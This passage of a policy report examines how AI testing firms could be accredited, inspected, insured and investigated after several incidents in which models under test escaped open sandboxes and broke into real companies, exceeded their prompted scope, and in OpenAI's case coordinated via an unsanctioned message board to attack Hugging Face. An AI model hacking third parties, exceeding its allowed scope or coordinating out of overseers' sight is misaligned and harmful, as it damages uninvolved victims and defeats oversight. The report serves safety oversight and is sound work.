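To be accredited as a testing laboratory, the firm that built the imaginary bakery would have to meet a written standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which UKAS's *Preparing for ISO 17025 assessment* describes as the general requirements for competence in testing and calibration. After the firm applies, UKAS works out how much effort the assessment needs and chooses a team. According to UKAS's *Overview of accreditation process* (2022), the assessors review records in detail, interview managers and users, and watch staff at work. They then make a recommendation, and UKAS decides whether to grant accreditation.

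Checks continue after a firm is accredited. Ringrow and Bryant, in *Maintain and Extend Accreditation*, describe a four-year cycle of three surveillance visits, each covering only part of the firm's work, followed by a full reassessment. The first visit usually comes six months after accreditation, and later visits are annual. UKAS procedures also allow unannounced assessments.

If a firm fails to meet the standard, the authority can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. ISO/IEC 17011 requires authorities to have a procedure for this, as The Biomedical Scientist notes. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* publicly lists each sanctioned organisation and the standard concerned. Suspension doesn't normally close a business, so it has the most effect when clients insist on accreditation. A suspended testing firm could carry on as before if developers kept hiring it.

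Accreditation is also organised by country. UKAS does not normally accredit organisations based outside the UK, so Irregular, an Israeli company, would probably have to apply to Israel's accreditation authority. Many national authorities recognise each other's accreditations, so the firm would not need a separate assessment in every client's country.

### What do the older schemes examine?

UKAS's *Laboratory accreditation* lists what makes a laboratory competent, including trained staff, calibrated equipment, valid methods, accurate records and suitable facilities. Much of this would transfer to hacking tests. A testing firm could calibrate its harness by running an old model through the same tasks every month. If the model's score moved by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up had probably changed.

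UKAS already applies the laboratory standard to computer security. Its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accountancy firm KPMG covers security testing of IT products and systems at customers' premises that meet set conditions. A schedule lists the tests that the accreditation covers. A firm could therefore be accredited for narrow hacking exercises but not for attacks on real software, and a client would have to read the schedule to find out.

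ISO/IEC 17025 falls short for this purpose because it mainly covers whether results are right. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs generally have to follow separate safety rules for containing them, and testing firms would need equivalent rules for containing models.

CREST, a non-profit body founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity companies in many countries. For full accreditation, CREST reviews a company's services, security practices, staff competence and governance, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*.

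CHECK is a stricter scheme that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs for tests of government and other sensitive systems. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires everyone on a test team to have a professional title in security testing and government security clearance. One named team leader is accountable for the test and the team's actions, and must be reachable throughout. The testing company has to agree the scope with the customer, including which machines are off limits. Afterwards it has to remove what it left on the customer's system, as far as possible, and erase the test data or move it to secure storage.

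Several of CHECK's rules would suit AI testing. The tester and the customer must agree on a realistic amount of time for a thorough test. Irregular could cite such a rule when a developer offers 48 hours. If a customer insists on an unsuitable test, the tester must record its objection in the report. The tester's contract must also let it give the NCSC a copy of the report. A similar clause in AI testing contracts would let a government see unwelcome findings even if the developer refused to publish them.

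The Bank of England runs CBEST, a scheme for testing important financial firms. The testers need accreditation through CREST. They attack live systems as a particular real attacker might, using intelligence gathered by a separate specialist, and the financial regulators follow the exercise.

| Scheme | People | Methods | Data handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Qualifications, training and experience | Valid methods, sampling and calibrated equipment | Accurate records and reports |
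| CREST | Staff competence | Testing approach and service delivery | The company's own security measures |
| CHECK | Professional titles and security clearance | Agreed scope, set method and a named leader | Certified systems, with test data erased or stored securely |
| CBEST | Accredited testers and intelligence specialists | Attacks on live systems, modelled on real threats | Few people told about the test |

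All three penetration-testing schemes assume that the system at risk belongs to a customer who agreed to the test. CHECK requires testers to warn the customer that every security test carries risk, and to confirm that the customer has plans to keep its business running. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked in Incident B got no such warning because it wasn't a customer. A standard for AI testers would also have to protect third parties who never agreed to a test.

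### Does any scheme cover tests of AI models?

CREST has launched two AI schemes since July 2026. On 28 July, Simpson (2026) announced the first, which covers security companies that use AI in their own work. CREST has since accredited ten companies under it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

The second, "Security Testing of AI", sounds more relevant because it is for companies that test other organisations' AI systems (Tarre, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, 25 August 2026). CREST assesses their expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind their findings. It expects them to examine the whole system, including the model's instructions, memory and connections to other software. Applicants must hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same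 time.

But Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes the work as testing AI "in client environments". A typical job might be checking whether a customer could trick a shop's chatbot into revealing other people's orders. The AI system is the target in that job, whereas the model is the attacker in Irregular's tests. CREST's launch announcements don't mention keeping an attacking model inside a sandbox.

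Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, has planned an AI Tester Accreditation Programme for companies that test generative AI applications. It was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. The foundation will assess each company's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, so companies have to show every year that they have kept up. The published criteria don't mention containment either, but they do include a commitment to do business in Singapore.

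Some accreditation work sounds similar but addresses different problems. In November 2025 UKAS accredited the standards company BSI to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI (BSI, 2025). The certificate covers how an organisation governs its use of AI. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces guidance for accredited bodies that use AI, and adds no new requirements.

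*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an international rulebook for outside evaluators. It mainly covers tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes tests of agents, which raise extra problems such as how to configure the sandbox, and refers readers to other documents for those. That was a reasonable way to divide the work, but an accrediting authority couldn't use this document to judge a hacking test.

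### *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI audits. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party work in which the auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

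The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They extend to the whole company because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company. In one version of this mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", an auditor might find the best-known product well controlled but never examine an internal research model, or an early version that the developer sent to a partner.

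Audits can vary in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more information and relies less on trust.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
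| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
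| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor bases most conclusions on evidence it gathered directly. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

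The auditors would need accreditation of their own. A basic qualification would cover AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and further ones might cover specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality controls. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work, which would help a small profession grow.

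An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would oversee the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The AI version would be a non-profit outside government, but government would have final approval of its standards. The overseer could inspect audits, revoke an auditor's accreditation and impose fines. It could inspect an audit, for example, by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

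### Would it reach a firm like Irregular?

Under this proposal, auditors would audit developers. Testing firms could be the auditors, or a lead auditor could hire them as specialists. The methods listed under AAL-1 include private tests for dangerous hacking ability, so Irregular's work on OpenAI's Astra could have been part of such an audit.

Irregular might then have needed accreditation, though under the paper's proposal auditors would be expected to have it only from AAL-2 upwards. The assessment would have covered its staff's knowledge and its quality management. One suggested speciality is "control", which in AI safety means preventing harm even from a model that tries to cause it. An examiner could count sandboxes as part of that speciality, but the proposal doesn't set a containment standard for the auditor's own test network. Its section on secure access is mostly about preventing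 leaks of the developer's secrets.

An audit of Anthropic might have uncovered the fault indirectly, since an auditor alert to portfolio blindness would ask what happens to models while partners have them. Testing the network directly would have been far more reliable than reading transcripts. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

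Brundage and colleagues also propose a legal "safe harbour" to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. Auditors have much less money than developers, and the fear of a ruinous lawsuit might keep them away from the riskiest models. It would be sensible to protect a firm that runs hacking tests from being sued by a developer that dislikes its results. But if the protection also covered lawsuits from a stranger whose database the model broke into, the victim could be left with nobody to sue. The paper warns against creating that kind of gap in liability.

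Many of its contributors work for organisations that could gain from a market in audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but a government that adopted the plan should get advice from people who wouldn't bid for the contracts.

### What could a standard for testing firms contain?

The draft requirements below are this report's own, not an existing proposal. They combine the containment advice that Anthropic and several governments published after the incidents with ideas from CHECK and ISO/IEC 17025. For each requirement, the assessor would need some proof beyond the firm's word.

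| Requirement | Proof | Likely effect on Incidents A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | A logged request to a public address, which must fail, before every run | Reveals the open connection in all four |
| Clear division of duties | A document that names who checks the network and who writes the prompt | Might expose the misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic |
| Stated scope | The actual prompts, with the permitted targets and actions | All four prompts fail; uncertain effect on the models |
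| Harmless names | A new search for each fictional name before each run | Helps in Incident B |
| A task the model can finish or abandon | A full rehearsal, including the command to give up | Might reveal the 24-hour shutdown in C and the broken command in D |
| Live monitoring | A staged violation, which the monitor must catch | Could stop all four soon after the model goes online |
| Incident handling | Records of near-misses, and a rehearsed plan for telling victims and other clients | Could turn Incident D into a warning before the other three |
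| Secure keys, transcripts and unpatched flaws | Access records and staff vetting | None |
| Valid measurement | Repeated runs on a reference model, with all settings disclosed | None |

The last two requirements would have made no difference to the incidents, but they belong in the standard because a sealed network doesn't prevent theft or wrong scores.

In July, Anthropic promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. If each of the four developers did this separately, Irregular would undergo four inspections of largely the same network. A single accreditation could replace much of this work, and developers without the staff to inspect a vendor properly could also use the results.

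### Would it have caught the open connection?

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the network was sealed, and their documents probably described it that way, so an accreditation assessor would have had to test the network to discover that it wasn't.

Irregular normally checked fictional names, so it would probably have met a requirement to have a procedure for checking them, despite the match it missed. A division of duties could also have been written down but not followed.

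Even an assessor who tested the network might have missed the fault. Suppose a firm has 40 test environments, four of which have an open connection, and the assessor tests five at random. The chance of picking at least one of the four is about 43%. If the assessor visits once a year on a random date and the fault lasts six months, there is about a 50% chance that the visit falls within that period. The overall chance of catching the fault is then about one in five.

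Annual visits therefore work well for catching a missing routine, but poorly for catching a particular misconfiguration. If the standard required a logged check before every run, an assessor could ask for the logs. A firm that never did the check would have none, whichever environments the assessor picked and whenever the visit took place. The assessor would then repeat a few of the checks without warning to make sure the logs were genuine.

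Incident D shows why accrediting only the testing firm would not be enough. The model couldn't abandon its task because of a mistake in Anthropic's own harness, so the accreditation would have to cover the whole test setup, including any part that runs on the developer's computers. KPMG's schedule is a useful precedent, because it extends to work at customers' premises if they meet set conditions. A rehearsal might not have revealed every problem, though, because the task would have looked solvable until the model itself made its target unreachable partway through the run.

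An assessor could have enforced the scope requirement just by reading the prompts. But Mythos 5 sometimes went outside the partial scope set in AISI's prompts, so a firm could meet this requirement and still have an accident.

### Can a standard keep up with the models?

Standards usually change slowly, and the current edition of ISO/IEC 17025 dates from 2017. The NCSC is quicker, reviewing CHECK every autumn and publishing changes in February, but AI can change a lot even in a year. A standard from 2025 might have allowed internet access in cyber ranges, which was AISI's normal practice until its accident.

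Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid rules can turn into box-ticking, while loose ones can let a company choose a lenient auditor. They suggest keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. This would work well for a rule about sealing the test network. The goal "No machine in the test can reach a public address" should still make sense in ten years, but a rule that named a particular sandbox program could be out of date within months.

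A more capable model may escape from a sandbox that held the previous one. The paper addresses this kind of problem with "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its force when they change. For a testing firm, one condition could be the ability of the models it handles. When a much stronger model arrived, the firm's accreditation for sealed tests would become provisional until the firm had rehearsed an escape attempt with that model.

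### Who could do the assessing without a conflict?

Very few people can judge the quality of a hacking test, and most of them work for developers or evaluators. An assessor from a rival firm would learn Irregular's methods, and one from a client would have reasons to be lenient. The lack of independent assessors is a serious objection to assessing the quality of the measurements, at least for now. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and might welcome the income.

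This objection is much weaker when applied to assessing containment. Any competent network engineer can check whether a sandbox has an open connection, and CREST's members include many companies that do harder work every day. An accrediting authority could start by assessing containment and data security, then add the quality of the tests once it had enough specialists. Until then, it would have to state on the certificate that only containment and data security were covered.

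Even with enough assessors, the industry might control the scheme. CREST is a membership body, and its chief executive said the standard for testing AI responded to members' requests. CREST also invited the first applicants for its July scheme to help shape what came next. Their experience is useful, but involving them lets companies influence the standard they will have to meet. Singapore's foundation is also consulting the industry, but it charges no fee, so it at least doesn't depend on the companies it accredits for income.

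The PCAOB, a government-backed overseer, has had this problem too. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay US regulators $50 million, partly because some of its senior staff had obtained confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB and from a contact who still worked there. Brundage and colleagues propose that an overseer for AI auditors have varied sources of funding and reserve a significant share of its board for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A similar rule for moves between the overseer and the auditors would address the KPMG problem more directly. The Gujarat trial suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays the assessor.

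### What can an accredited firm still get wrong?

The PCAOB has overseen audit firms for two decades, and its inspections still find bad work. Of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023, 46% had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate was 34% in 2021 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB picks many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

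These figures support both inspecting auditors and distrusting them. Without the PCAOB, investors wouldn't know how often auditors fell short, and anyone who relies on an AI testing firm today is in roughly that position. But an accredited testing firm could easily have a similar failure rate, and a developer that saw the certificate might stop making its own checks. That would be a loss, because a client found the fault in Irregular's case.

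DigiNotar is a closer parallel, since it sold security. It was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. Auditors had repeatedly found that it met the European standard for such companies. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public. The news came out in late August, after an Iranian user noticed a warning in his browser.

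The security company Fox-IT investigated and found basic failures: outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and an administrator password that was easy to guess. The certificate company kept the computers that issued certificates in a very secure room, but people could reach them over the network from its management system. A visiting auditor could have been satisfied with the room's security and missed the network connection, and an assessor at Irregular could have made the same kind of mistake.

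DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks, after browser makers stopped accepting its certificates. The audits had not made it secure, and the penalty came from companies that could refuse to rely on it. Developers can also refuse to use a testing firm, but that would be harder because there are so few to choose from.

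## Who else could check the testers?

Developers could check testing firms without waiting for an accreditation scheme, because they decide who gets their unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, could have refused to start any test until it had inspected Irregular's network. Governments, insurers and independent investigators could also check the firms, though most would need new laws or contracts to do it well.

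### Developers inspecting their own vendors

Unlike an assessor who visits once a year, a developer can inspect the exact network its model is about to enter, with the right harness attached, on the day of the test. It can also withhold the model if the network fails the inspection. A client, Anthropic, found the fault in Irregular's tests.

But the developer wants results before its launch, so it has a reason to accept a hurried inspection. Outsiders never see the report. The developer is also poorly positioned to find its own mistakes, such as the broken command in Anthropic's harness that kept the model in Incident D from giving up. Each developer sees only its own tests, so if Anthropic had found the open connection in January 2026, the other three would have been no safer unless somebody had told them.

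The developers could fix that last problem by inspecting Irregular together. The European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines (2019) let banks that share a supplier pool their audits of it, and say they should not rely solely on the supplier's certificates for critical services. Irregular's clients could likewise send one team and share its report, so that they all heard about any fault it found. The public would learn of the findings only if the developers agreed to publish a summary.

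### What has METR found so far?

Anthropic has also asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's tests. Their agreement, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, gives METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic said it would allow as much time as METR thought necessary.

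The eight weeks ended on 4 November if they began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December, or to have reported on the testing accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was still settling the scope of that review in August. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own assessment of the accident alongside what it called an independent report on AISI's website. That report may well be independent of Anthropic, which trained the model, but it can't replace an outside review of AISI, because AISI ran the test.

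METR has finished a similar job at OpenAI. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They studied how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. METR's summary, reposted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, lists what was out of scope, including OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned fixes. Those are serious omissions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next test.

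METR has worked under quite different terms from one job to the next.

| Subject of METR's work (2026) | Access | Developer's power over the text | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Six days on the premises | Redaction | August |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | October |
| Automated-research section of the same report | The private report and extensive other data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | November |
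| The four incidents in Irregular's tests | Transcripts and Anthropic's staff | Not public | None found |
| AISI's accident | Undecided in August | Not public | None found |

Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it was still critical. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although it agreed that the risk was probably low. They say that Anthropic's feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR is evidently willing to disagree with a company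 that it depends on for access, though readers would never hear of a review that a developer had vetoed.

Anthropic's description of the agreement for METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents does not mention access to Irregular's staff, logs or network. Without that access, METR could explain in detail why Claude attacked real companies but might not be able to say why the connection was open or why Irregular didn't notice.

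In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

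Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's employees began working at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them now have company equipment and desks there, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. They will see more than a visitor could, but the objection about authority still holds because Anthropic could end the arrangement. That objection matters less for investigating an accident than for supervising a company, since an investigator can be useful without the power to punish, provided that people have to answer its questions.

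### Could AI have its own accident investigator?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, works out the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine an airline or ground a plane, but it can subpoena records and witnesses. US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that an investigation does not turn into a trial.

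Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since 2016 for a National Algorithms Safety Board on the same model. METR made a narrower proposal after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

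A board with the NTSB's powers could have demanded records from Irregular and all four developers. It could then have published a single timeline and victim count using consistent definitions, which no company has done. It could also have read the messages between Irregular and Anthropic and worked out which had misunderstood the other.

The board's hardest task would be finding out about accidents. An airliner crash is obvious, but at least two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed that a model had broken in. The board would need a law requiring testers and developers to report break-ins, and preferably near-misses too. It would also need technical help from the companies under investigation. The NTSB needs the same kind of help, so it lets manufacturers take part in its investigations, which gives them some influence over the facts it gathers.

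The closest American precedent in computing, the Cyber Safety Review Board, is discouraging. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it reviewed major hacks but could not issue subpoenas. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese break-ins at telephone companies. The board's deputy chair had been Heather Adkins, the Google executive who later explained Gemini's three break-ins, and she would have had to recuse herself from any investigation of those break-ins. A new board would be safer if Congress created it, with fixed terms for members and strict rules on conflicts of interest.

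### When should governments run the tests themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for airliner safety, nuclear plant cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. For each, it estimates how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how concentrated the industry is.

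Governments did more of the auditing where failures could do more harm, as with nuclear plants and aircraft. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices, which do less harm when they fail and are too numerous for officials to examine one by one.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. A policymaker first asks how critical an audit is, because critical audits call for independence from the company. The policymaker then asks whether there are so many audits that only private firms could keep up, and finally picks the kind of auditor that fits both answers. Applying these steps to advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and require sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle security audits and simpler tests under public oversight.

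Hacking tests don't fit neatly into either group. A tester like Irregular usually just sends prompts and reads the replies, which puts its work among the simpler tests. But the model may be unreleased and have reduced safeguards, and it may produce a working attack on a real product. These are strong reasons for government involvement. Inspecting a tester's sandbox, by contrast, is an ordinary security audit. By this logic, a government might run the most dangerous tests while private network engineers inspected every sandbox, including the government's own.

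The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits worked. It assumes that a regime works better when the auditor suits the risk. This is plausible, but it could make a poor arrangement look well designed just because it has lasted a long time.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would also need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They report that specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. An AI institute would have to compete with the developers to hire similar specialists.

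One body can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests first identifying who is capable of writing a given test, based on criteria that include expertise, money, security clearance and access to the model. The choice among those candidates then depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough given the risk. A less independent author is more acceptable if a public body could easily verify that the test works.

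One of their examples is a test of cyber misuse in which the tester sees only a model's outputs. They conclude that governments should fund several outside groups to write such tests, and perhaps also require developers to write some that others can verify. They reason that plenty of people outside government understand hacking and that much of the necessary information isn't classified.

That advice still works for puzzles with planted flaws, but it is less convincing for a suite like FrontierCyber, where success can mean finding a new way into a product that people use every day. For those tests, a better option from the memo seems to be having a government institute and a contractor write them together. Irregular's engineers could still build the network, but the government would pay them and could keep the results secure.

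Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies broker the deals between developers and testers. An institute could negotiate access for a small tester and make the tester less dependent on developers' money. The institute would also see the contracts, and might notice if one didn't specify who had to check the network. In the short term, it could take on a tester's legal liability. That would bring more firms into the market, but they would have less reason to prevent accidents if they never had to pay for them.

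AISI's accident shows that government-run sandboxes can fail too. Governments also have a conflict of interest that Irregular lacks, because their intelligence agencies hack other people's systems. Irregular reports the new flaws it finds, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep them for its own use. The US government has a formal process for deciding when to do so. If a government tests whether models can find zero-days, someone outside the agency that would benefit should probably decide whether to keep them secret.

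### Would insurers be stricter?

Insurers lose money when a company they cover has an accident, so they have a reason to inspect, even if a client friendly with its tester does not. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang propose in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers, auditors and standard-setters work together on AI. Insurers would charge less to companies that met a standard, auditors would check whether companies met it, and the standard would change as claims came in. The three founded a company that sells insurance for AI agents, so they would benefit if the idea were adopted.

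An insurer could make a logged network check before every run its main condition for covering a testing firm. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of an accident that costs $2 million, so the insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year. If the check cuts the chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to $40,000, and the insurer can afford both to pay an inspector and to give the firm a discount.

Nobody has enough data to put real figures in that calculation, because there are very few testing firms and most of the known break-ins happened within seven months. An insurer might refuse to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance also works only if the firm expects to pay for its accidents, and victims who never learn of a break-in don't make claims.

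Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers usually do less to prevent losses than supporters of regulation by insurance assume. The best use of insurance here may simply be to compensate victims. A developer could require its testers to carry enough cover that an outsider they harmed would not have to rely on the finances of a firm with 50 employees.

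### What would mandatory testing do?

All these checks would matter more if the law required outside testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a law in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. In September, in a remark quoted by Gyges, Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, a lab can currently dismiss the evaluators it hosts, and a law could change that.

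Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has METR in its offices and an established testing programme, while a new rival would have to pay for both from a smaller budget. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does for most of its duties, but that would also exempt a small developer with a very capable model.

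A mandate would also give testing firms much more work, and at awkward times. Suppose it covered ten developers with four major releases a year each, and each test took one team two weeks. Two teams, each working 40 weeks a year, could handle the 40 tests if the releases were evenly spaced. If five developers wanted to launch in the same fortnight, the testing firms would need five teams.

Guaranteed demand would help established firms refuse unreasonable deadlines or survive losing an offended client. It would also attract new firms, some with little experience containing models. If the law took effect before anyone was checking sandboxes, it could cause more accidents like Irregular's.

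Who chooses the tester would matter just as much. A law that required developers to buy a test but let them choose the seller would recreate Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. Amodei's proposal would be much stronger if a public body assigned the testers, or at least repeated some of their tests.

### Who checks METR, or a government institute?

Every one of these solutions adds another organisation that can fail. METR (2026) has disclosed two security lapses. In March, a researcher put an app online without realising that its login protection had stopped working. An attacker asked one of the app's AI agents for its access key to public models, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work also uses huge amounts of computing. The developer had also supplied the credits free, so there was no spending limit to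 trigger an alarm.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes nobody stole sensitive data in either case. It also says an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own tests, and it has promised a fuller update. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so an initial scan is only mildly reassuring.

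If METR checks Irregular, somebody has to check METR, and then somebody has to check that checker. Having several imperfect checks that fail for different reasons helps more than adding a final auditor, who would also need checking. If each check has a 30% chance of missing a fault and they are fully independent, two will both miss it 9% of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7% of the time. But if all three rely on the same faulty software, or on the same assurance that the network is sealed, the second and third add almost nothing.

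Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes in an evaluation. METR's account of its own lapses is a good example, though METR showed the post to several AI companies first and made minor wording changes at their suggestion. An evaluator could promise in advance to publish something about every job, even if it could disclose only the terms and the fact that the client had blocked the rest, so that outsiders could notice when a report was missing.

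When evaluators rotate, a new one may find what the last one overlooked, which gives the earlier one a reason to be careful. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, so the pool of evaluators may grow. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that repeatable tests matter as well as access. A new evaluator that can re-run a test can catch errors it would miss by only reading the report.

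National accreditation authorities such as UKAS already undergo peer evaluation by teams from their counterparts abroad. AI evaluators could do the same, but two that review each other may both be lenient. A ring of at least three would be safer, with METR reviewing AISI, AISI reviewing a third body, and the third body reviewing METR, because no reviewer could directly repay a lenient report. METR receives funding from AISI, but its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove, which should cover that funding.

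When evidence is public, people don't have to trust the reviewer as much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. If experts don't yet agree on how to judge the evidence, an auditor's verdict is mostly an opinion, and others need to see the evidence behind it.

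Anthropic published the transcript of Incident A, but it can't publish every transcript without exposing victims' data or attacks that others could use. When evidence has to stay private, an evaluator can at least say what is missing. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's word.

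Checking whether a sandbox was sealed requires much less trust. A logged request to a public web page either failed or succeeded, and a second engineer can repeat it in seconds. Testing firms could publish the number of runs, failed checks and incidents without revealing a client's secrets. A government institute that has to keep its tests classified could do the same, because an attacker couldn't learn how to break into anything from a count of failed network checks.
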